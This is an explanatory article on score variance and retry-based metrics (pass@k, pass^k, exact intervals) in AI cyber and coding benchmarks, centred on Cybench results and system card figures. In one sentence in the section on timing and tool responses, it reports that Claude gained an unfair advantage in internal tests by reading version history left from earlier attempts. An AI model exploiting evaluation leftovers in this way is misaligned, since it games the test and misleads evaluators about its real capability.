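# Run-to-run variance and retry-based success metrics in agentic cyber benchmarks

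## How cyber agents are tested and how success is counted

AI developers, government institutes and university groups test how well AI agents can hack. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and read the results. The tester gives the agent a suite of security tasks, often only a few dozen, and reports the percentage it solves. Developers and governments take that percentage as a sign of how much help the model could give an attacker.

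The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, with nothing changed between them. Run-to-run variance is how much the agent's score varies for this reason when it repeats the whole suite. Testers may also allow several attempts at each task, in which case the score depends on how many of them must succeed. An agent will look much stronger if it needs at least one success in five attempts than if all five must succeed.

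### One attempt at a capture-the-flag task

Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), puzzles from security competitions in which the player finds a weakness in a program or server and uses it to recover a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from four competitions for professionals and publishes the whole testing procedure.

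An attempt begins with a prompt that gives the goal, the address of the target server if there is one, and a list of the files provided. The agent works in a container (an isolated environment on the tester's machine) running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work. The target server runs in a separate container that the agent can reach only over the network. The agent's files may include a copy of the server's code, but with a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is only on the server.

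The attempt then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the model reads its memory and writes a response. In Cybench, the response contains a reflection on the last result, a plan, reasoning, a log of past steps and one action. The action is either a command or an answer. If it is a command, the scaffold runs it, which may change the state of the container, and adds the output to the memory for the next round. Cybench's standard agent keeps only the opening prompt and the last three rounds in memory.

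An attempt ends when the agent submits an answer, right or wrong. The evaluator gives it a 1 if it matches the stored flag and a 0 if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also gave a 1 if the real flag appeared in the output of a command, even if the agent never submitted it. If the agent doesn't answer, the attempt stops at a limit, which they set at 15 rounds for agents working without hints. They also capped tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) at 6,000 for input and 2,000 for output, apparently for each response. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned nothing under the output cap, so they raised it to 32,768 for that model. Other tests cap the total number of tokens or the hours.

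An attempt can also crash, for example because the container runs out of memory or the connection to the model drops. Such an infrastructure failure doesn't show whether the agent could have found the flag, so the tester has to decide whether to score the attempt as a failure, repeat it or leave it out.

### Why repeated tests give different scores

**Random choice of tokens.** At each step a language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a routine called the decoder draws one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens, whose probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A setting called temperature makes these probabilities more or less even. Halving it raises the most likely token's probability to 87%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 45%. Even if the most likely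 token had a probability of 99.9% at every step, the decoder would choose it 2,000 times in a row in only about 14% of cases. Most departures from the most likely token change only the wording, but one inside a command can change which file the agent opens. The agent then gets a different output, which affects everything it does afterwards. The draws are fixed by a seed, the number that starts the computer's pseudo-random generator. With the same seed, model, prompt and numerical conditions, the decoder produces the same text token by token. Repeating an attempt this way helps with tracing a fault, but the attempt may not be typical, and one that succeeds under one seed may fail under another.

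**Servers that give different outputs at the same settings.** Commercial model services can vary in their output even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch size. In the passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company identifies the unpredictable load on the server, which changes the batch size, as the main cause. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit can change which one scores higher. Above temperature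 0, the same rounding shifts the tokens' probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this shift is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Setting a random seed does not prevent these rounding differences. Testers who run a model on their own machines can control the batches to some extent, but customers of a commercial service cannot, and the provider may also update the model between runs.

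**Timing and tool responses.** The same command does not always return the same result. It may finish just within its time limit on an idle machine but time out on a busy one, or the target server may not be ready when the agent first calls it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a clean environment for every attempt, because leftover files or exhausted memory can make several attempts fail together. Leftovers can also help an agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks, mostly office and media work, three times each, and injected faults like those caused by timeouts and rate limits. The share of tasks an agent solved at least once in three attempts stayed fairly stable, but the share it solved all three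 times fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

A benchmark score depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose. Cybench uses forty tasks from four competitions, and forty tasks from four other competitions would have given a different score even for an agent that behaved identically every time. The effect can be large. In the first Cybench results, agents without hints solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, so the score depended heavily on how many quick tasks the suite contained. Statisticians would call this task-sampling variance, and repeating the runs does not reduce it. A thousand runs of Cybench would show very precisely how an agent does on those forty tasks, but not how it would do on others. This variance is easy to overlook because every run uses the same tasks and the scores may agree closely.

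### Per-attempt success, pass@k and pass^k

Take one task, and let p be the probability that a single attempt solves it. If attempts do not affect one another, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. Averaging over the tasks in a suite gives the three measures in common use:

- per-attempt success, or pass@1: the average of p
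- pass@k: the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k": the average of p^k, the probability of success in all k attempts

Pass@k and pass^k are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

The idea behind pass@k comes from research on code generation. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated line-by-line descriptions into code and tried combinations of candidate lines until one passed the tests. It measured "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within B trials, and reached 44.7% with a limit of 100 trials. The trials were not independent attempts, because the search began with the most likely combination and could use error messages to guide later trials.

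Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call this measure pass@k and credit it to Kulal and colleagues. They had OpenAI's Codex model write up to 200 programs per problem, each independently of the others. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the score of someone who makes k attempts and can tell which of them worked. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the best of 100 samples was selected by running the tests, but 44.5% when it was selected using only the model's own confidence. In a CTF, the flag shows whether an attempt worked, and an attacker who can retry and can see when an attempt has worked is in a similar position.

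*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also reports that the best temperature depends on k. For one of the paper's smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied and only one of them has to be right. A tester who sets an agent's temperature for single attempts may therefore understate what the agent can do with many.

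Three years later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. The benchmark has agents handle returns and flight bookings for simulated customers, work that requires consistent success. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

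### Estimating the measures from a limited number of attempts

A tester does not know p. What the tester has, for each task, is c successes in n attempts. The standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Suppose an agent solved a task 3 times in 10 attempts and the tester wants figures for k = 2. Ten attempts form 45 pairs. Of these, 21 contain no success and 3 contain two. Pass@2 for the task is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

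The formulas average over every group of k attempts that the tester could have drawn from the n. With n = 10 and k = 2, this gives a much less noisy result than scoring only the first two attempts. That simpler method is also correct on average, but it gives only a yes or no for each task and ignores the other eight attempts.

Another shortcut is to put the observed rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k, which gives 51% and 9% for k = 2. These estimates are wrong even on average because the calculation amounts to drawing attempts with replacement. The same attempt can be drawn twice, and it always matches its copy, whereas two separate attempts can have different outcomes. On average, the shortcut understates pass@2 and overstates pass^2 by p(1 − p)/n. Chen and colleagues found that some of the error in pass@k remains even when n is more than five times k.

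Their proof that the subset formula is correct on average starts from the binomial distribution of c, the number of successes in n attempts. The probability of exactly i successes is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). This is multiplied by C(n−i, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts without a success, and the three counting terms simplify to C(n−k, i). Once (1 − p)^k is factored out, the remaining terms sum to 1 over i, because they are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts. The expected share of groups without a success is therefore exactly (1 − p)^k. The same argument with successes and failures exchanged covers pass^k.

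In both formulas, k can be at most n. When k equals n, there is only one group, so the estimate for each task is again a yes or no. Ye and colleagues use three attempts per task and k = 3, so they count the tasks that an agent passed at least once and those that it passed every time.

The n in these formulas has to be the number of separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes code that instead uses the number of unit tests, the small automatic checks run on a single submitted program. A program that passes 4 of its 10 checks then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets a perfect 1.000, even though both are failures because a correct program passes every check. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to "current implementations" in general, but the only faulty code they show is from their own test framework, CodeBench, and their estimate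 that it inflates scores by 0.85 to 0.97 comes from synthetic data. It is unclear how common the mistake is. There is little opportunity for it in cyber tests that score a single flag. There is more in tests that break a task into intermediate questions, as Cybench can, because someone could enter four right answers out of five as four successes in five attempts.

### Two suites with the same average

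A per-attempt score doesn't show how successes are spread over the tasks. An agent could average 50% on one suite by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest, and average 50% on another by having a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

| Suite | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always solved, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every task a coin flip | 50% | 97% | 3% |

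Retries don't raise the score on the all-or-nothing suite, where the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. On the coin-flip suite, where the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, five attempts at a task all fail about 3% of the time (0.5^5) and all succeed equally rarely. These are the two extremes, and any other suite with an average of 50% has a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) between 50% and 97% and a pass^5 (success in all five) between 3% and 50%. The all-or-nothing suite gives exactly 50% on every run, while the score on 40 coin-flip tasks varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

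A published average is therefore not enough to calculate pass@5. Putting 50% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 97% for both suites, which is badly wrong for one of them. The formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results then averaged. According to Anthropic's guide, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by ten attempts. That is true of tasks with intermediate success rates, but a suite can contain many tasks that an agent always or never solves.

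The τ-bench result shows that real tasks lie between these extremes. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of solving every retail task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 2%. The measured figure was about 25%, which means GPT-4o solved a sizeable group of tasks nearly every time and did much worse than 61% on others. A single run cannot reveal this variation, but two attempts per task begin to, because both attempts always give the same result in the all-or-nothing suite and do so only half the time when each task is a coin flip.

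### The exact interval for one task

An agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an estimated success probability of 30%, but quite different probabilities could easily have produced the same count. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies. For counts of successes, the standard cautious choice is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934.

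The 95% interval for a success rate is called "exact" when its limits come directly from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts, the lower limit is the success rate at which c or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which c or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. For 3 successes in 10 attempts the interval runs from 7% to 65%, and for 5 in 10 from 19% to 81%. These intervals are somewhat wider than necessary, since they often contain the true rate in more than 95% of cases.

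The interval is most useful when an agent never succeeds. The common textbook approximation, which builds a margin from the observed rate, then gives a range of zero width around 0%, as if the tester had proved the task impossible. The exact method sets the lower limit at 0 and finds the upper limit from the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.025 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

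which is 31% after ten failures and 3.6% after a hundred. Some testers want only an upper limit and put the whole 5% on that side. They replace 0.025 by 0.05 and get 26% and 3.0%, close to the rule of thumb that the limit is 3/n once n is fairly large. A result should state which version it uses.

These limits are less reassuring when an agent can retry. Ten failures are compatible with a p of 26%, which would give an agent a 95% chance of at least one success in ten further attempts. The same holds for any number of attempts n: after n failures, the one-sided upper limit on the chance of success in another n attempts is 95%. To show that an agent is unlikely to succeed within k attempts, a tester needs many more than k failures.

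According to Anthropic, when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard. To guard against broken tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task in Cybench and checked automatically that each script still worked.

The exact interval assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same success probability p. Ten attempts that all fail because the container has too little memory are closer to one observation than to ten. The interval also applies only to a single task. Pooling ten attempts at each of forty tasks and entering n = 400 gives a narrow interval that ignores the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so a suite's score needs a different calculation.

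## Cybench: forty tasks, from first results to full marks

### Difficulty in minutes and hours

Before Cybench, the public CTF benchmarks for AI agents took their tasks from student competitions. InterCode-CTF used a contest for high-school students, and the benchmark's makers needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. The NYU CTF Dataset used a university contest. Both rated difficulty by points assigned before any competitor tried the task. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University wanted professional tasks and a measure of difficulty based on how people had performed.

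Cybench's 40 tasks come from HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert, competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation of faulty programs and a miscellaneous group. For each task, Cybench records the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes and are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

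First solve time is an objective but rough measure, because it reflects the best of many teams rather than a typical one and depends on who entered. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing times across competitions.

Cybench also uses recent tasks, so that their solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data. Nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for seven of the eight models tested.

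### One attempt each for eight models

In the main experiment, each model attempted each task once, without hints. With 40 tasks, every score is a multiple of 2.5 percentage points. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for the number of tasks solved out of 40.

| Model | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 17.5% | 7–33% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.5% | 4–27% |
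| Claude 3 Opus; OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 10.0% | 3–24% |
| Llama 3.1 405B; Mixtral 8x22B; Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 7.5% | 2–20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5.0% | 1–17% |

These intervals treat the 40 tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, an approach that a later section examines. All the intervals overlap. The lower limit for first-place Claude 3.5 Sonnet is well below the upper limit for last-place Llama 3 70B.

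All the models faced the same tasks, so comparing them task by task can be more sensitive than checking for overlap. In the case most favourable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved both of the tasks that Llama 3 70B solved and five more. If neither model were better, each of those five would be a coin flip, and one model or the other would win all of them 6% of the time (2 × 0.5^5). If Llama solved any task that Claude didn't, the evidence is weaker. By the usual 5% standard, the run therefore doesn't show that the best of the eight models was better than the worst. The smallest lead that could pass this test is six tasks, or 15 percentage points.

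Zhang and colleagues also tested each model in a second mode, in which they broke each task into intermediate questions and gave them to the agent in order, ending with the request for the flag. These questions work as hints, and GPT-4o solved seven tasks with them instead of five. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral and Gemini each solved one task fewer with hints than without. The hints or the different limit on rounds (five per question, instead of 15 for the whole task) may have caused these drops, but chance would also often produce a drop of one task.

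The relation between first solve time and success is much firmer than the ranking. Of the tasks below the 11-minute cut-off, 73% were solved without hints by at least one model. Zhang and colleagues found the same cut-off in further tests, in which they ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three times per task with each of four scaffolds. The two models together made 24 attempts at each task above the cut-off, and all of them failed.

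### Three attempts instead of one

In those further tests, Zhang and colleagues took "the max of the attempts", which presumably means that they counted a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded (pass@3). With the standard scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks, the same number as with one attempt, while GPT-4o went from five to seven. The two leading models of 2024 therefore tied on pass@3, although they were 5 percentage points apart with one attempt.

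The other scaffolds changed the scores by similar amounts:

| Scaffold, best of three attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 | 7 |
| Response contains only the action | 6 | 5 |
| Interactive terminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, because the interactive terminal and web search helped Claude and hurt GPT-4o. That may well be right, but without hints Claude gained only one task and GPT-4o lost at most three. With hints, Claude solved 11 tasks using the interactive terminal and 7 using the standard scaffold, a difference of four that is still smaller than the six needed above.

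### The climb to 100%

Anthropic runs Cybench on its new models and publishes the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany a release. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a per-attempt success rate of 0.82, against 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reported 0.93 and called the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores were too near the maximum to show further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February and reported 0.90 per attempt and 100% pass@30.

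The rise from 17.5% in 2024 reflects changes in the agents' setup as well as better models. The 2024 agents had 15 rounds per task and kept only the last three in memory. Anthropic's agents had a code editor, several terminal sessions at once and a set of standard security tools. The section on attackers who can retry covers how much an adapted agent can add.

Anthropic also left out one of the 40 tasks when it tested Opus 4.5 and three when it tested Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, citing "infrastructural and timing constraints". It is unclear whether tasks that are awkward to run are also hard to solve. If Sonnet 4.6 had failed every attempt at the three missing tasks, its pass@30 on the full suite would be 92.5% and its per-attempt success 83%. If it had solved them every time, the figures would be 100% and 91%.

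### What a perfect pass@30 can hide

Anthropic made 30 attempts per task, so pass@30 counts the tasks with at least one success. This is a lenient measure, because an agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%, chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. At 5% per attempt, the chance is still 79%.

Even across a whole suite, pass@30 can hardly distinguish an agent that usually fails from one that never does. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each of 37 tasks on any one attempt would have a one-in-five chance of scoring 100% pass@30. With a 20% chance on each task, it would get a perfect score about 96% of the time.

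The per-attempt score of 0.90 rules out such a weak agent, but it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Thirty attempts at each of 37 tasks make 1,110 attempts, and a score of 0.90 means 999 of them succeeded. Sonnet 4.6 could have solved every task 27 times out of 30. It could also have solved 33 tasks every time and the other four nine times in total. Both patterns give exactly 0.90 per attempt and 100% pass@30. With three attempts per task, however, the expected score is almost 100% in the even pattern and about 92% in the uneven one. If a task counts only when all five attempts succeed, the even pattern gives 57% and the uneven one 89%. A table of successes for each task would show which pattern is closer to the actual results.

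### Two sets of scores for the same models

In Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, three older models score higher on Cybench than they had in February. A bar chart compares them with the new model, which succeeded in every attempt on 35 Cybench tasks. A summary on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website lists the chart's values.

| Model | Opus 4.5 card (39 tasks) | February 2026 cards (37 tasks) | Mythos Preview card (35 tasks) |
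|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 1.00 |

Neither the number of attempts nor chance alone explains the change. Anthropic made 30 attempts per task with the older models and 10 with Mythos Preview, but this difference affects only the precision of a per-attempt score, not its expected value. With 30 attempts per task, repeating the whole test would typically move Opus 4.6's score by less than one percentage point, but the score rose by seven points.

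The smaller set of tasks could explain part of the rise. Suppose the 35 tasks were all among the earlier 37, and Anthropic had dropped the two on which a model did worst. Dividing the same successes by 35 instead of 37 would raise Opus 4.5 from 0.79 to at most 0.84, which is below its later score of 0.89. The same calculation takes Opus 4.6 to at most 0.99, just short of 1.00. Only for Sonnet 4.6 could dropping two tasks that it almost always failed come close to explaining the whole rise. These limits don't hold if the new subset includes tasks that the old one left out.

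Anthropic's explanation is that the grader had marked some successful submissions as wrong. In February, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each had at least one recorded success on every task, so the grader can't have rejected every correct answer to any of those tasks. The errors must have been intermittent or depended on how the agent wrote its answer. In the results, such errors look the same as an agent that sometimes fails, so some of Opus 4.6's apparent 7% failure rate was probably due to the grader.

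The settings may also have changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched off extended thinking, left the effort setting at its default and gave the model a separate tool for thinking between steps. The cyber sections of the February cards describe the agent's tools but not these settings. Anthropic also does not name the tasks in each subset, give the number of misgraded attempts, or explain whether it regraded the old attempts or made new ones. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the seven-point difference for Opus 4.6 came from easier tasks, corrected grades or different settings.

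The old figures also remain published. By 6 March 2026 Anthropic had listed corrections to the Opus 4.6 card on four dates, and some changed a score on another benchmark by only a tenth of a point, but the Cybench score was still 0.93. A reader who compares that 0.93 with the 1.00 on the Mythos Preview card would see progress, although the two models score the same on the later test.

### A test with three answers per attempt

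*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) reported Cybench results for more than a dozen models under different rules. The models were tested on a 39-task version from Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent could run commands and Python code. Each model made three attempts per task, 117 in all, and its score was the average across them. An attempt counted as a failure if it cost more than a cap, usually $2.10, or if the model refused the task.

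Their best model, GPT-5.5, solved 94.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2%, although Anthropic had reported 1.00 for the older Opus 4.6. This gap doesn't show that the newer model is worse. At most five of the 39 tasks were missing from Anthropic's 35, which could account for up to 13 points. Opus 4.8 also refused in five of the 117 attempts, which could account for another 4. Even then, at least 6 points remain, and the cost cap is a likely reason. When Kassianik and colleagues rescored an earlier run of Opus 4.8, counting every attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure, its score fell from 74.4% to 55.6%. GPT-5.5 lost less than 3 points under the same rule because it solved most tasks cheaply.

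One of their rules works in the opposite direction. Kassianik and colleagues let the agent submit up to three answers, whereas in the 2024 tests a wrong answer ended the attempt. Suppose an agent's first answer is right in 70% of attempts and wrong in 20%, and it gives no answer in the other 10%. It scores 70% under the 2024 rule. If it can try again and corrects half of its wrong answers, it scores 80%, and both scores would be reported as per-attempt success. Cybench puts one obvious wrong answer, a dummy flag, in the agent's own files. An agent that submits it fails at once under the 2024 rule but has two more tries under the 2026 rule.

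These extra answers are hidden retries, but they help less than fresh attempts. The agent keeps the same container, memory and remaining budget, so it may simply repeat its mistake. If each fresh attempt at a task has a 70% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 97% of the time. Extra answers can raise the success rate by no more than the share of attempts in which the first answer is wrong. Kassianik and colleagues don't report how often a second or third answer was correct, so the size of the effect in their results is unknown.

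| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Answers per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, eight models | 40 | 1 | Share solved | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, two models | 40 | 3 | Best of three | 1 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 30 | Average; at least one success | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 35 | 10 | Average | Not stated |
| Kassianik and colleagues | 39 | 3 | Average | Up to 3 |

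Two of these tests used three attempts per task but scored them differently. A task solved once in three attempts adds a full point under the 2024 rule and a third of a point under the 2026 rule.

Refusals and service failures can matter more than any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%, and Claude Fable 5 refused every time and scored zero. Kassianik and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 models again on 23 July, after their account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, and Sol scored 87.2%. They don't attribute the whole change to verification, since the provider may have altered other things between the runs. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, a change that chance could produce with three attempts per task. Connection and service errors ended six of MiniMax M3's attempts. Its score is 76.5% if those count as failures and about 81% if they are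 left out. The lower figure measures the model together with its provider, as the study intended, while the higher one is closer to the model's own ability.

The study reports costs of $1.16 per solved task for GPT-5.5 and $3.18 for Opus 4.8, about three times the cost per successful attempt. The total for Opus 4.8 was $94.58. Under a cap of $2.10 per attempt, 39 attempts could cost at most $81.90, so the total must cover all 117 attempts. But the study divides it by 29.7, the number of tasks solved in an average run, instead of by the roughly 89 attempts that succeeded. Dividing by successful attempts gives roughly $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $1.06 for Opus 4.8. This lowers an attacker's expected cost per solved task but doesn't change the order of the models.

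### What full marks leave unmeasured

Mythos Preview's perfect score is strong evidence about the 35 tasks as a group. If its average chance of success on them were below 99%, the probability of 350 successes in a row would be less than 3%. The score is weaker evidence about any one task, because ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a success probability as low as 69%.

A full score also hides differences between the models that reach it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 1.00 on Cybench. On CyberGym, a suite of 1,507 tasks in which agents reproduce known weaknesses in open-source software, Anthropic reports 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives nearly saturated benchmarks as one reason people underestimated the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Another is that some testers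 had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

Harder tasks than Cybench's existed when Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. The February cards also cover CTFs that the company had developed with outside experts. Anthropic combined these with the Cybench tasks and sorted them all by subject. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each solved 16 of 18 cryptography tasks and 5 of 7 tasks on exploiting insecure server software. Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, so each model failed all 30 attempts on four of these tasks.

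Anthropic has since put more weight on tests with real software. In one, it gave the model five attempts from each of 50 groups of Firefox crashes, 250 in total, to turn a crash into a working exploit. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, whichever group it started from. Although the test has more tasks than Cybench, they were really variations on a few, and an interval that treated them as 50 separate tasks would be much too narrow. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published later in 2026, highlights this test along with ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym in its summary of cyber results.

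Full marks may also partly reflect memorisation. The tasks that were recent enough to protect the 2024 results from this problem are now old. The competitions' organisers published detailed solutions, and Zhang and colleagues released their code and the details of their runs, according to the Cybench website. Their paper also includes the flag for one task. The training data for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 included internet data up to May 2025, months after all of this had appeared. A model that had memorised a flag could submit it without solving the task, and the evaluator would score the attempt as a success.

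Kassianik and colleagues show how large such an effect can be on a different public benchmark, in which agents investigate a past attack using security logs. When they gave the models only the questions, without the logs or any other tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points, compared with 81.0% with tools. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%, compared with 88.4%. They ran this check only on the defensive tasks, so the share of Cybench successes that depend on memory remains unknown.

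## Repeating the same test: 60,000 runs of coding agents

Few published Cybench results show how much an agent's score changes when it repeats the whole suite. The largest measurement of this comes from coding rather than hacking. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project, and the fix counts as working if it passes unit tests.

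The three researchers, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized model with downloadable weights, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training in coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds. One was nano-agent, a minimal program they wrote themselves, and the other was R2E-Gym, which has more features. They tested every combination at the temperature the model's developer recommends and again at temperature 0, and ran each of the resulting 12 configurations on the whole suite ten times.

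The table gives the average score of the ten runs, followed by their standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
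| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Devstral-2 had the widest gap, scoring from 60.6% to 66.6% on nano-agent at temperature 0. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent will differ by three points or more about one time in six, and a reader who thought they came from different agents would see an improvement.

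Detecting a true difference of Δ between two agents with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² runs per agent, where σ is the standard deviation of single-run scores. If σ is 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. The formula assumes σ is known, but σ can't be determined from a single run. These run counts apply only to comparisons on these 500 tasks, because the formula leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

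Scores still varied at temperature 0. The abstract reports standard deviations "exceeding 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0", but the six figures in the table range from 1.0 to 1.8. Four are higher than at the recommended temperature and two are the same. This is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. Temperature 0 clearly lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores, by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may get a less capable agent whose scores vary just as much.

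### How a rounding difference becomes a failed task

The chain of causes starts with rounding differences, which arise when batch sizes change on the server. Rounding can depend on the order of operations. In an extreme case, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts first it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines found that a graphics processor repeating one calculation on the same inputs gets exactly the same result every time, so the hardware is not the source of the randomness. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also gives batch size as the main cause for SGLang, a program for running models on servers, and mentions its cache, which reuses earlier calculations.

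These differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token scores highest. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

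A model reads its own earlier tokens before choosing the next one, so once two attempts differ, their inputs differ too. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task and recorded the first token that differed. On nano-agent at the recommended temperatures, the median position was token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B. Temperature 0 only delayed the split, to tokens 56 and 32. An agent has probably not run its first command by then, which suggests that the cause was rounding on the server rather than a difference in tool output.

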